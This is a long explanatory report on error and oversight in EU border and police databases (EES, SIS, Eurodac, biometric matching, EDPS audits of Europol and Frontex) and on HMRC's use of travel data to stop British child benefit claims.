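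These are counts of people turned away at the border. Calling the right-hand column a count of overstayers is misleading, because it includes people who had used exactly 90 days and broken no rule, and people who had days left but planned a trip that would have taken them over the limit.

The refusals are also weak evidence of what the EES itself achieved. Of the 19,985 refusals in the first quarter of 2026, guards made 7,202 because the traveller had not justified the purpose and conditions of the stay, and 2,705 because of an SIS alert. Guards could have refused entry on either ground before the EES existed. The same applies to many of the 1,500 people whom the Commission described as serious security risks.

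The EES should help most in enforcing the 90-day limit, which accounted for 4,353 refusals in that quarter. But eu-LISA states that the automatic calculator was unreliable during the roll-out, because many border posts were not yet recording entries and exits, and that EU law required officials to disregard its results. The agency therefore published no overstayer figures for the period. Guards should have based the 4,353 refusals on passport stamps or other evidence, and any who relied on the calculator broke the rules.

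From 10 April, eu-LISA has to publish the number of overstayers by nationality, age, sex and place of entry. The required quarterly statistics do not include the number of presumptions that travellers rebutted, although officials have to record each successful rebuttal in the system. That number would be the simplest available measure of wrong flags.

Even a small failure rate could matter, because most visitors leave on time. Suppose a million people visit and 1% of them really overstay.

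| Share of exits not recorded | Real overstayers listed | People wrongly listed | Share of list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 990 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 99 | 1% |

If half of the 210 million crossings by September were exits, a failure to record one exit in 1,000 would have left about 105,000 people with a stay that had no recorded end.

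### Turning faces and fingers into numbers

The EES also tries to identify each traveller. Visitors who need no visa give four fingerprints and a face image, and the shared Biometric Matching Service converts these into templates.

To make a face template, the software finds the head in the picture, straightens it and passes it through a neural network, which produces a list of a few hundred numbers. Engineers have trained the network to produce similar lists for two pictures of the same person. A fingerprint template mostly records where ridges end or fork and in which direction they run. The software compares two templates, calculates a similarity score and declares a match if the score is above a threshold.

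A one-to-one search, or verification, compares a traveller with a single file, such as the one linked to their passport, while a one-to-many search, or identification, compares them with everyone in the database. Guards need identification when a visitor first registers, to check whether they are already on file under another name.

Biometric matching can fail in two ways. A false match links two different people, and a false non-match fails to recognise the same person. Raising the match threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. Worn or damaged skin also makes false non-matches more likely. Yang and colleagues give the example of some guitarists, whose fingertips are too worn for the scanner. At an automatic gate, an official checks such travellers manually.

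The suspensions may explain why the passenger at Schiphol had several files. If a border post registers a visitor without fingerprints or a face image, nobody can run the one-to-many search that would have found the visitor's existing file, and the visitor may get a new one.

### How accurate is the matching?

The two interoperability regulations set no maximum error rate for the matching service. They leave its performance requirements to a technical decision by the Commission, and they call for searches that work within time-critical procedures such as border checks.

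The meaning of any such limit depends on whether it applies to each comparison or each search. Jones reports that the Common Identity Repository will be able to hold 300 million records at first. A one-to-many search of a full repository makes 300 million comparisons.

| False matches per comparison | Average false matches in one search of 300 million records | False matches if everyone is compared with everyone |
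|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 300 | 45 billion |
| 1 in a billion | 0.3 | 45 million |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.0003 | 45,000 |

The last column matters because the EU wants to detect duplicate identities across whole databases, which involves about 45 million billion pairs of records.

If the limit is instead one wrong result in every 1,000 searches, the false match rate per comparison must be about one in 300 billion for a database of 300 million records. Several good fingerprints together can come close to that rate, because two strangers would have to resemble each other on every finger. A face alone is much weaker evidence. Even at one wrong result per 1,000 searches, registering the almost 50 million visa-free travellers that planners expected to have on file by 2025 would produce about 50,000 false matches.

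In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a study of 189 face recognition algorithms, using about 18 million photographs of more than eight million people. With many algorithms, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common in some demographic groups than in others. In photographs from visa and immigration files, false match rates were highest for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people born in Eastern Europe. False matches were also more common for women than for men, and for children and old people than for middle-aged adults. False non-match rates differed much less between groups.

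NIST sorted these photographs by country of birth, so the study does not measure skin colour directly. Some algorithms from Chinese companies did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matter at least as much as skin colour. Several of the most accurate algorithms showed no measurable difference between groups in false matches in one-to-many searches. Face recognition has improved a great deal since 2019, so the study is a better guide to which groups face more errors than to how large the gaps are today.

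In a hypothetical example of such a gap at a border, 40 million travellers are each searched once with a false match rate of one in 1,000, and another 10 million with a rate ten times higher. The larger group would have 40,000 false matches and the smaller one 100,000. The smaller group would make up a fifth of travellers but have more than 70% of the false matches.

Age is a particular problem for the EES, because children under 12 give no fingerprints. Border posts recorded 978,940 fingerprint exemptions in the first quarter of 2026, including those for people physically unable to give prints. The system has to identify all these travellers by face, and NIST found that children's faces are among the easiest to confuse. The obvious remedy is to take prints from younger children. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre concluded in 2013 that fingerprint recognition can work well from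 the age of six if officials take good-quality images. But this would mean that several million more children, most of them on holiday, would have to give fingerprints.

### Yellow, green, red and white links

The Multiple-Identity Detector, still in development, will use these matches to link files. Whenever an official creates or updates a file in one of the connected systems, it will compare the fingerprints, faces, names and travel documents with those in the other systems. It will not look for duplicates within a single database, so it would not have helped the passenger at Schiphol.

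If the data agree, the detector will create a white link automatically. If they conflict, it will create a yellow link and an official will have to decide.

| Link | Typical situation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Same fingerprints but different names, or same name but different fingerprints | Nobody has checked the conflict yet |
| White | Same fingerprints, and the names agree or differ for a good reason | One person, nothing wrong |
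| Green | Same or similar name, different fingerprints | Two different people |
| Red | Same fingerprints under different names without a good reason, or two people using one identity or passport | Suspected identity fraud |

A woman who applied for a visa under her maiden name and enters under her married name would get a yellow link. An official would change the link to white once she has shown a marriage certificate. Two men called Ahmed Hassan with the same birth date would also get a yellow link, which should turn green once an official sees that their fingerprints differ.

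The authority that created or updated the file normally makes the decision. This is a border guard for an EES file, a consulate for a visa file and an ETIAS office for a travel permit. If the link involves certain police alerts in SIS, such as one for a person wanted for arrest, the decision is made by the SIRENE bureau, the national office that handles such alerts. At the border, the official should finish within 12 hours where possible and must give the traveller a chance to explain. During a transitional year, the ETIAS Central Unit at Frontex is responsible for working through conflicts among existing files.

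No authority may decide against someone solely because of a red link. The person must normally receive a written notice that names the responsible authority, unless this would endanger security or an investigation. These safeguards are valuable, but officials who later look at the file will still see the red link and may find it hard to ignore.

If only 2% of 50 million files produced a yellow link, officials would have a million conflicts to resolve. At ten minutes each, that is a full year's work for about 100 people. Officials with that workload may trust the software's match, and if they accept a false one, an innocent person becomes a suspected impostor.

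### The supervisor's objections and the Commission's case

In its April 2018 opinion on the plans, a year before the EU adopted them, the EDPS argued that interoperability was more a political choice than a technical one and would mark a "point of no return" in how the EU uses these databases. It warned that a breach of a central store with the biometric data of millions of people could do serious harm. It said that routine police access to data collected for other purposes would violate purpose limitation, the rule that authorities may use personal data only for the purpose for which they collected it. It also asked the Commission to clarify how common identity fraud among foreigners was.

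The Commission had proposed the scheme in December 2017, arguing that linking files would expose people who use several identities and spare honest travellers who share a name with somebody on a list. It denied that it was building a single database, since each system would keep its own access rules. Jones quotes an earlier commitment from 2010, in which the Commission wrote that a single EU system with many purposes would be "a gross and illegitimate restriction of individuals' right to privacy".

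Legislators addressed some of the EDPS's concerns. Under the final regulations, police may search the identity repository during a street check only if national law specifically allows it, and normally only if they cannot establish the person's identity by other means. Legislators kept the main structure the Commission had proposed, including the central store.

The Commission is right that fingerprints can clear people with common names. The many police matches that German officials discard in airline checks suggest that name confusion is a real problem. But a green link needs fingerprints or a face image in both records. ETIAS collects neither, so if a first-time visitor shares a name with a suspect, there will be nothing to compare until the visitor reaches the border. An alert that contains only a name and a birth date also lacks the data for this comparison.

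There is less evidence on fraud. In the first quarter of 2026, guards refused entry to 142 people for false travel documents and 58 for false visas or residence permits, together 1% of all refusals. The detector is meant to catch people with two genuine passports in different names, who would not appear among those 200, so the figures cannot establish that identity fraud is rare. The EU committed itself to a central store of 300 million records without an answer to the question the EDPS had asked.

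The missing exits support a different criticism. Jones argued in 2020 that connecting databases that already contain errors lets those errors affect more decisions. For example, if Kofi, the electrician from Ghana, flies home after his sister's wedding and Schiphol fails to record his departure, the revised visa system will find the apparent overstay when he next applies, and a consular official in Accra may refuse him. Before the systems were connected, the same gap might have led only to an awkward conversation at the border.

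## Police alerts, asylum records and what supervisors found

An alert on a person in the Schengen Information System (SIS) allows officers in about 30 countries to arrest, watch or keep out that person at one government's request. Around three-quarters of SIS alerts concern lost or stolen documents, but alerts on people matter more because the officer who acts on one usually knows nothing else about the case.

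### How one country's mistake becomes another's refusal

Rafael, a hypothetical Brazilian builder, overstays in Belgium. The immigration office orders him to leave, bans him from the Schengen area for three years and enters the ban in SIS. Rafael appeals from São Paulo and a Belgian court cancels the ban, but nobody deletes the SIS alert. The next spring he flies to Madrid to see his brother.

The Spanish guard scans Rafael's passport and finds an alert for a Belgian entry ban. The alert matches his passport, name and birth date. With narrow exceptions, the guard has to refuse entry to anyone with such an alert, and she can't delete it, because only the country that entered an alert may change it. Spain's SIRENE bureau can ask its Belgian counterpart whether the ban still stands. If no answer comes that evening, Rafael will probably take the next flight home.

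The EES will then keep a record for three years that Spain refused him entry. The refusal will also count towards the refusal rate for Brazilian men of his age, which can influence the ETIAS screening rules. Even if Belgium deletes the alert a week later, the record and its effect on the rate will remain, because Spain did refuse him.

The EU's Court of Justice limited this kind of reliance in 2006, in Commission v Spain. Spain had turned away two Algerian men married to Spanish citizens because Germany had listed them in SIS. The Court held that Spain should first have checked whether either man posed a genuine, present and sufficiently serious threat. The ruling rests on the rights of EU citizens' families, so it would not help Rafael unless he had, for example, a Spanish wife.

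### National habits

Countries also differ in whom they list. Under the EU's 2008 directive on returns, a country must impose an entry ban if it gives a person no time to leave voluntarily, or if the person fails to leave. In other cases the ban is optional. Two people with the same history can therefore be treated differently depending on which country caught them, with one free to come back the next month and the other banned from the whole area. Since 2023, countries have had to enter these bans in SIS.

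The differences are harder to see with alerts for discreet checks. Under such an alert, officers in other countries note where a person is, how they are travelling and who is with them, and report this without telling the person. Police may enter one for someone they expect to commit serious crimes, judging mainly by past offences. France has for years entered far more of these alerts than any other country. This may be a reasonable response to the terrorist attacks it has suffered, or French police may list people on weaker evidence, and a guard in Helsinki who gets a hit can't tell which.

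Countries can run different searches under the same rule. *EU information systems supporting border control* (European Court of Auditors, 2019) reported that most countries compared airline passenger lists with SIS, while France read the SIS rules as forbidding it. A suspect whom only Italy had listed could therefore book a flight to Paris without triggering a hit in the French passenger checks.

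### What the auditors found in SIS

The audit is the most detailed public study of data quality in SIS. The auditors visited border posts in Finland, France, Italy, Luxembourg and Poland, and interviewed officials at the Commission, Frontex and eu-LISA. They surveyed border guards across the EU and the four associated countries, and received 951 replies.

The auditors found alerts with the first name in the surname field, and others with a missing or incomplete date of birth. As a result, a guard who searched for a name could get hundreds of results, mostly false positives, and had to check them by hand. The auditors worried that guards would overlook the real hit among them. The same incomplete alerts caused many of the false matches in airline passenger checks.

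Alerts that include a full date of birth produce far fewer false matches. Suppose that 20,000 women called Maria Silva cross the Schengen border in a year, that their birth dates are spread evenly over 50 years, and that SIS holds an alert for one other Maria Silva. If the alert gives her full date of birth, about one innocent traveller will match it. If it gives only the year, 400 will, and if it gives no date, all 20,000 will.

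Since April 2017, eu-LISA has run a monthly automatic check for some of these faults, such as badly transliterated names or a field in which an official has typed "UNKNOWN". The monthly reports showed about three million warnings on an average of 82 million records, or about one for every 27 records. This is not an error rate, because a warning marks only a possible fault and the check can't find a false alert that is properly filled in, such as Rafael's.

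eu-LISA sends details of the warnings only to the country concerned and sees only totals itself, so it can't tell whether this month's three million warnings are new or the same as last month's. The auditors saw no significant reduction in warnings over time, and neither eu-LISA nor the Commission had the power to make a country correct its records.

The Commission replied that every SIS alert is complete, because an official can't create one without the mandatory data. Authorities add other details only if they have them and think it safe to include them. This is a reasonable defence when nobody knows a suspect's birth date, but it doesn't explain why a first name would appear in the surname field.

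Most countries search a national copy of SIS, which is another source of error because it has to stay identical to the central database. Evaluators found discrepancies in Poland and France, so checking the same passport in different places could in principle give different results.

The EU's main way of finding such faults was to send a team of national and Commission experts to each country once every five years. The auditors thought these evaluations thorough but slow. The Commission could take a year to adopt a report, and almost two years could pass after a fault was found before the country first reported what it had done about it. After two years, Poland had carried out 79% of its recommendations, while Italy was still working on 15% of its own. France had carried out 87% after four years.

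More than half the guards surveyed said they had at some point been unable to consult the systems when deciding whether to let a traveller through. The question was whether this had ever happened, so the answers don't show how often it did. Poor connections were a known problem on ships and moving trains.

Several of these faults have since received attention. At the time of the audit, only ten countries had said they were ready to search SIS by fingerprint. Since March 2023, officers everywhere have had to run a fingerprint search if they can't establish a person's identity any other way, which should clear most of the women called Maria Silva when the alert contains prints. A 2018 law gave eu-LISA and the Commission a formal role in data quality for SIS, VIS and Eurodac. In response to the audit, national ministers in the Council of the European Union recognised the importance of better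 data quality procedures and faster data entry. A 2022 regulation tightened the deadlines for evaluations but lengthened the cycle from five years to seven. Each country is still responsible for the accuracy of its own alerts.

### Late and swapped fingerprints in Eurodac

Eurodac exists mainly to establish which country must examine an asylum claim, often the one where the applicant first entered the EU. When someone applies for asylum or crosses a border irregularly, officials have 72 hours to send their fingerprints to the central system.

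At least one country missed the deadline every year from 2003, when Eurodac started, to the 2019 audit. In 2017, fifteen countries exceeded it on average, and Spain averaged 30 days. A person whom Spanish police caught on a beach could apply for asylum in France two weeks later, and French officials would find no match, so France would have to handle a claim that was probably Spain's responsibility. The rules allow some delays, but the statistics don't separate those from the rest, so part of the Spanish average may have been lawful.

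A late record mostly moves work from one government to another, but a wrong record can lead to someone being sent to another country. If an official attaches one woman's fingerprints to another woman's file, a later search may suggest that the first woman applied for asylum in a country she has never visited, and the authorities may try to send her there.

FRA (2018) studied Eurodac, SIS and VIS through fieldwork in 2015 and 2016. About half of the border and visa officials it interviewed spoke of data entry mistakes in their systems, according to FRA's announcement of the results. The causes included misspelled names, a lack of interpreters and fingerprints assigned to the wrong person. The interviews don't show what share of records was wrong. Mistakes were also probably more common than usual during the fieldwork, which coincided with the largest arrivals of refugees in decades.

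Before Eurodac was enlarged in June 2026, an official who got a hit had no name or photograph to compare with the person being checked. Having both should make swapped fingerprints much easier to notice. But officials can make spelling mistakes in the added fields, and a misspelled name can later cause a conflict between files that somebody has to resolve.

Under the new Eurodac rules, officials take fingerprints from children aged six and over, where the minimum age used to be 14. FRA had warned that matches become less accurate as a child grows, and that the risk of a wrong match increases when the prints or face images are more than five years old. Eurodac keeps asylum applicants' data for ten years, so officials could compare a 16-year-old's prints with those taken when she was six. FRA's researchers also heard allegations that officials had used force to fingerprint children.

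### When a government abuses an alert

All of these errors are accidents. A government can also list somebody on purpose, for reasons that have little to do with crime.

The best-known examples involve Interpol, the police organisation to which almost every country belongs. A red notice asks police everywhere to find a person and hold them for extradition. Interpol's constitution forbids it to act in political cases, but it depends heavily on what the requesting government tells it. In November 2018, Thai police arrested Hakeem al-Araibi, a Bahraini footballer on his honeymoon in Bangkok, because of a red notice that Bahrain had requested. Australia had already recognised him as a refugee from Bahrain, and Interpol's policy bars it from issuing notices against refugees at the request of the countries they fled. Interpol withdrew the notice within days, but Thailand kept him in prison until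 February 2019.

Al-Araibi's case shows the same weakness as Rafael's. Interpol corrected its record quickly, but another country had already acted on it and started its own proceedings.

When officials search Interpol's databases through the European Search Portal, EU law requires that the search reveal nothing to the country that issued the notice. Without this rule, a hostile government could learn which border post an exile had just reached.

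Since October 2026, SIS has accepted "information alerts", a new route by which claims that a government outside the EU makes to Europol about a suspect can lead to an alert. According to the EDPS's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the supervisor had advised Europol on how to avoid using these alerts inconsistently or disproportionately. Their proper use depends largely on whether Europol's staff can recognise when a foreign ministry is presenting a political accusation as terrorism.

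EDPS (2026) summarizes the EDPS's inspection of Europol in The Hague on 2 and 3 July 2025. The inspectors found that Europol's procedures for searching SIS were mature and raised no significant concerns. But Europol had too few staff to monitor its own use of SIS actively and mostly reacted to problems after they appeared. The inspectors expected this weakness to matter more once information alerts started, which happened 15 months after the visit.

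### The order to delete data at Europol

The EDPS's best-known order to Europol dates from January 2022. National police forces send Europol large amounts of raw data, such as the contents of a seized phone network. A copy of one server can contain messages from thousands of people, including traffickers, their relatives and tradespeople they once hired. Europol may process data only about certain categories of people, mainly suspects, their contacts, victims and witnesses, so it has to sort the data first.

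The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that Europol had kept huge datasets for years without establishing whether the data were linked to crime. The Verge's *Europol ordered to delete petabytes of data not clearly linked to crime* describes a store that police agencies in the member states had supplied over six years. One petabyte is a million gigabytes. The EDPS gave Europol six months to categorise each new dataset and a year to categorise the old ones, after which it had to erase any data it had not categorised.

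Europol objected that the order would hurt its ability to analyse large datasets for national police, whose investigations often last longer than six months. The objection was serious, because investigators may not know that a phone number matters until a second seizure a year later connects it to a murder. But the same reasoning would justify keeping everyone's data indefinitely, since almost any number might matter one day.

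A few months after the order, the EU's legislators amended Europol's governing law. The new version gave Europol more time to sort data. Its transitional rules also gave the agency a legal basis, under certain conditions, to keep processing data it had already collected, including the old datasets that the EDPS had told it to clear.

The EDPS went to court, arguing that the change undermined its independence and made its order pointless. In November 2026 the EU's Court of Justice rejected the case without deciding whether the law was valid. The European Parliament, the Council and the Commission may challenge any EU law, but the EDPS, like a private person, has to show that the law directly affects its own legal position. The Court found that the EDPS had not lost any powers.

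The ruling leaves the EDPS with no remedy of its own when legislators rewrite a rule it has just enforced. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös*, an article for the Swedish campaign site Femte juli, goes too far in concluding that the ruling makes the supervisor meaningless. The EDPS can still inspect Europol, ban an activity or impose a fine. Alexandersson also acknowledges that the Court did not declare the amended law lawful. Somebody whose data Europol kept could still challenge that law, although few people know that they are in a seized dataset.

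### Parallel systems and face searches

A newer allegation is more serious because it concerns data that the supervisor may never have seen. In May 2026 the German newsroom CORRECTIV and its partners reported in *They protect the law while breaking it* that Europol had built and run data analysis platforms outside its normal controls. The article relies on leaked emails, internal documents and former officials. It describes a tool known as the "Pressure Cooker" that staff had used secretly for years and might still be using.

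Nineteen members of the European Parliament then asked the Commission to act, according to Computer Weekly's *MEPs urge European Commission to take action over Europol's shadow IT*. In July, three activists complained to the EDPS, including the Dutch campaigner Frank van der Linde, whose data went through the Pressure Cooker according to a former senior Europol official. The activists also accuse Europol of deliberately hiding the activity from the supervisor, according to Computer Weekly's *Complaint urges ban on unlawful Europol processing of personal data*. In early November, the EDPS opened a new investigation into Europol's handling of sensitive personal data (Oren, 2026, *Europol Faces Renewed Scrutiny Over Data Protection Failures*).

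If the allegations are correct, the inspections before 2026 covered only part of what Europol was doing. In 2025, the supervisor closed its follow-up to the 2017 to 2019 inspections because Europol had carried out most of the recommendations.

The July 2025 inspection also examined face recognition. Europol's software always returned 50 candidates for a search, although the EDPS had recommended a minimum similarity score or a shorter list. If the database holds one photograph of the person, at least 49 of the 50 faces belong to somebody else. If it holds none, all 50 do, but the list may still suggest to the reviewer that one of them is a match.

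Europol has trained reviewers compare the faces and check one another's work, and the inspectors had no specific criticism of this review. But the software's logs did not record the similarity scores or the order of the candidates, so nobody could check later whether reviewers tended to pick the face at the top of the list. By default, the logs kept only the latest 250,000 entries instead of three years of entries, and Europol could not produce logs showing that it had deleted images after a case expired. An older face recognition system was still running alongside the new one, on images that did not meet the agency's current quality standards.

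The inspection produced 29 recommendations on these and other subjects, including Europol's data exchanges with companies and foreign governments.

### What migrants told Frontex

Frontex officers interview people who have just crossed the EU's border without permission, asking about routes, prices and smugglers. Some interviewees name other people. Someone they name may have organised the boat crossing, but may also be a passenger whom the smugglers forced to steer, or a man against whom the interviewee has a grudge.

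Jones and colleagues trace the use of these interviews to "Personal Data for Risk Analysis", a joint project between Frontex and Europol. Frontex wanted to collect genetic data and information on sexual orientation, and to cover victims and witnesses as well as suspects, against the advice of its own data protection staff. It put the project on hold after press coverage and criticism from the EDPS and members of the European Parliament.

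The EDPS audited Frontex's headquarters in October 2022 and reported in May 2023. It found that Frontex was systematically passing information about alleged suspects to Europol without assessing whether Europol needed it. The law governing Frontex requires it to check that each transfer is strictly necessary.

Frontex answered that the interviews were voluntary and anonymous, the Associated Press reported in *EU data authority launches probe into Frontex migrant interview breaches* (2023). The EDPS doubted both claims, and its audit concluded that the information could identify vulnerable people seeking protection. Frontex also did not address the main problem, that people who had never spoken to it could end up in a police database because of what someone else had said.

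Frontex stopped the transfers five days after receiving the audit report. EDPS (2025) announced in January 2025 that its investigation had found a severe breach of the Frontex law, but it issued only a reprimand because Frontex had stopped so quickly. In the meantime, Frontex had sent Europol data on suspects only once, after an individual assessment, and the two agencies were discussing criteria for future transfers.

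A reprimand records a breach but does not require the agency to do anything more. The EDPS chose not to use its stronger powers, so its decision did not order anyone to find and remove the records that had already reached Europol. Those records matter more than the new criteria to a man whom a frightened stranger wrongly named on Lesvos in 2021.

The audit made 32 recommendations. By May 2025 five were still pending, and another ten had become part of a separate investigation into the interviews. The EDPS closed its follow-up on 28 November 2025, after Frontex adopted rules on collecting data about suspects and sending it to Europol. The EDPS left the remaining security measures to Frontex.

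The separate investigation concerns whether the interviews are fair to the people Frontex questions, who may be exhausted and in no position to refuse. It includes an inspection on Lesvos in 2023. The EDPS formally opened the investigation in 2024, partly because Frontex had been slow to carry out the audit's recommendations. In 2025 it sent Frontex a preliminary assessment listing suspected infringements.

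### Audits of the central databases

The EDPS also audits the databases that eu-LISA runs. It sent its final report on VIS to eu-LISA, the EU institutions and national regulators in October 2025, ten months after the fieldwork. The audit covered security vulnerabilities, data breaches, user accounts and the logs that show who looked up what. The EDPS examined Eurodac in December 2025, as it must at least every three years, and expected to finish that report in 2026.

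Audits like these can reveal whether a clerk still has access to VIS after changing jobs, but not whether a consulate typed an applicant's name correctly or whether Belgium should have deleted Rafael's alert, because national authorities enter those data and national regulators supervise them. FRA's *The Law Enforcement Directive* (2026), a study of police data protection in every member state, identifies problems with police understanding of the rules and compliance with them, the resources of their data protection officers, and the effectiveness of supervision. These problems weaken the checks on most SIS records, because those records begin with the police.

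Of the 23 actions the EDPS counted in 2025 concerning the EU's police, justice and border bodies, 18 were advisory, three were investigations or complaints, and two used its powers to correct a breach, both against Europol. The EDPS presents the emphasis on advice as a sign that it deals with risks before enforcement becomes necessary. This is plausible for new software that Europol has to submit for an opinion in advance, but less convincing for the interview data, which Frontex was already passing on systematically when the EDPS audited the agency.

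Both agencies may soon receive more powers. In June 2026 the Commission proposed a new law that would give Europol wider powers to collect and share data, according to Computer Weekly's *EU proposes tech-backed expansion of Europol policing agency* (2026). According to Statewatch's *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026), Europol would gain unprecedented access to data on current and potential cross-border investigations. On 27 October the Commission also proposed a new law for Frontex. Salzano's *The 2026 Recast Proposal for Frontex Regulation* (2026) describes a large expansion of the agency's role in deportations and in cooperation with countries outside the EU, along with changes that raise serious concerns about oversight. Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate the Frontex text. The EDPS's investigation of the interviews had reached only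 a preliminary assessment by the end of 2025.

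## Benefit checks that use nationality, residence and travel records

Many benefits depend on living in the country that pays them, so benefit offices need to know who has moved abroad. Some governments have searched their own files for claimants who seem to have left or who have foreign ties. These searches have affected families, and auditors, regulators or courts have examined several of the searches. The EU's shared border databases are not used for this, and the EESSI network only carries documents about individual cases.

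### Britain's child benefit checks

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants must normally live in the UK. After a claim for a newborn, HMRC may have no further contact with the family until the child turns 16, so it relies on parents to report that they have emigrated. HMRC originally estimated that it lost between £10 million and £30 million a year to unreported emigration, at most about 0.2% of its spending on the benefit.

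In 2023 HMRC and the Home Office agreed to pilot a search of travel records for claimants who had been abroad. According to HMRC's *Data Usage Agreement* (2026), HMRC sent the Home Office claimants' names, dates of birth, addresses and National Insurance numbers (which identify people in the tax and benefit systems). The Home Office searched its passenger data for these claimants and sent back the departure date, destination and any return date of anyone who seemed to have been out of the country for 12 weeks or more.

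According to the agreement, HMRC wanted the destination so that it could compare it with the claimant's nationality and see whether a migrant had gone back to their country of origin. A flight to Warsaw would therefore look more suspicious for a Polish claimant than for a British one, although Polish parents living in Britain have more reason to visit Warsaw. The agreement that replaced it in July 2025, HMRC's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026), provides for weekly matching and still includes the destination. Its published text does not mention nationality, but HMRC withheld parts of it.

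The data matching usually found the right person, but HMRC then wrongly treated the lack of a recorded return journey as a sign of emigration.

### Unused tickets and flights home through Dublin

The passenger data comes mainly from lists that airlines send before departure. These lists include people who missed the flight or cancelled, according to *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. The UK does not collect border control data on people leaving. It has data on people entering, but not in the systems the Home Office uses to share data.

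A family could appear to have emigrated when it had never left the country. Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, cites a mother whom an airline turned away because her child had an epileptic seizure. HMRC later stopped her benefit based on the passenger list.

Others did travel but came back by a route the matching did not cover. The first checks used only flights, so a family that flew to France and returned by ferry still seemed to be there. In Northern Ireland, people often fly home through Dublin because it is cheaper, then drive across a land border that has no passport checks. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* describes a Belfast mother, originally from Italy, who lost her payments after a short trip there. The Detail, a Northern Irish investigative news site, broke the story with the Guardian.

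The EES makes the opposite mistake when an exit record is missing, because the visitor then seems to have stayed in Europe. In both systems, people who travel more are more likely to have a missing record. If one return journey in 500 went unrecorded, a family that flies abroad four times a year would have about a 4% chance of at least one missing return record in five years, against 0.2% for a family that flies abroad once in that time. Parents with relatives abroad would therefore be wrongly flagged more often, even if HMRC ignored nationality.

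A later trip would not necessarily correct the record. If a family's return by ferry in May is not recorded and they next fly back into Britain in December, a rule that looks for the next recorded return will find an absence of seven months.

### What the pilot showed

HMRC tested the idea in 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office returned 4,262 matches. HMRC removed 79 of them because, for example, the claimant had died or was posted abroad as a public servant. The results for the other 4,183 were as follows.

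| Outcome in the pilot | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 2,245 | 54% |
| Eligible, found after HMRC stopped the payment | 1,411 | 34% |
| Cleared by an employment check before any contact | 527 | 13% |

The travel data wrongly flagged about 1% of the nearly 198,000 eligible claimants. Even with this low false-alarm rate, 46% of the matches were wrong, because only about 1.1% of all claimants were ineligible emigrants. This is a milder form of the base rate problem that arises in searches for terrorists.

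The employment check used Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct income tax. If a claimant had a British wage during or after the supposed absence, experienced staff dropped the case. This raised the share of flags that were correct from 54% to 61%. It could not help the self-employed or parents without a job, and it caught only 27% of the wrong matches.

HMRC judged the pilot a success because its other Child Benefit checks found fraud or error in only about half the cases they opened. It expected to find around 75,000 ineligible claims over five years. At the pilot's rates, there would also be about 65,000 wrong matches. The employment check would catch some 18,000 of these, but about 47,000 eligible families would still lose their payments for a time. In its equality assessment, HMRC had accepted that some eligible claimants would be affected. It estimated that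 they would make up less than 1% of recipients and called the effect on them a small administrative burden.

### What HMRC changed before expanding the checks

The larger exercise began in August 2025. By the end of October HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries, and in every case it stopped the payments before hearing from the parent. It had also made the process worse than in the pilot in three ways.

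The best-known change was moving the employment check to the end of the process, after the payment had already stopped. HMRC had planned to use staff experienced in checking tax credits, but they were not available in time, and it considered the check too difficult for the temporary workers who replaced them. Staff made the decision at a workshop in May 2025, and no senior official was responsible for approving it.

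The same workshop approved a new letter for everyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). It had 14 pages and more than 70 questions, because some people who move to these countries keep their British benefit under the Brexit withdrawal agreement. Parents who had gone to Spain for a week had to answer these questions too. The evidence HMRC asked for could include bank statements, travel tickets, and letters from a school and a doctor.

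The third change, which was unplanned, was that the matching covered absences over the previous five years instead of 12 months. HMRC noticed this only after the checks had begun. Some parents came under suspicion because of an absence before the birth of the child they were claiming for.

The Detail's *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands* quotes internal HMRC documents that called the risk of travel data wrongly showing families as having emigrated "remote" and "tolerable", and the severity of any harm "minimal". "Remote" was incorrect, because the pilot had found the data wrong in nearly half of the matches.

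### How many stops were wrong

The published figures have changed a great deal, and many articles still quote the old ones.

| Date of count | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | About 17,000 | 1,109 | 5,600 |
| April 2026 | 14,156 | 9,010 | 628 |
| 27 July 2026 | About 14,400 | About 9,300 | About 100 |

The January figures, reported in PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026), made the checks look almost useless, with under 5% of suspended claims confirmed as wrong. HMRC corrected the figures in March after further quality checks, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). The corrected number of eligible families at the end of January was 13,100, not 17,000, so HMRC had reported almost 4,000 families as cleared but later counted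 them elsewhere.

The April count comes from the National Audit Office. According to the latest figures, in a letter to Parliament of 2 September from HMRC's chief executive (Marks, 2026), about 61% of the stopped payments had belonged to eligible families.

The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* gives a lower figure of more than 8,000 eligible claimants. That figure leaves out 5,327 families who also lost their payments, which HMRC restored after it brought back the employment check in late October, so 14,400 is the better count of wrong stops.

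Neither figure in the 61:39 split is fully reliable. HMRC ends a claim if the parent does not reply, and in January it treated the parents in the 5,600 unanswered cases as having left the country. The number of ineligible claims then rose from 5,000 to 9,600 in February. About half of the "ineligible" verdicts may therefore be based on a parent's failure to reply. That is reasonable evidence of emigration, because people who have emigrated will not see letters sent to their old British address, but people who have moved within Britain will not see them either. By July the ineligible total had fallen by about 300, mostly because parents asked for a review and provided more evidence.

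HMRC may also have kept paying some parents who had left the UK. During the autumn, it let parents confirm by telephone, without documents, that they lived in the UK, and some may have done so falsely. HMRC thought the employment check it had restored was less thorough than the one in the pilot.

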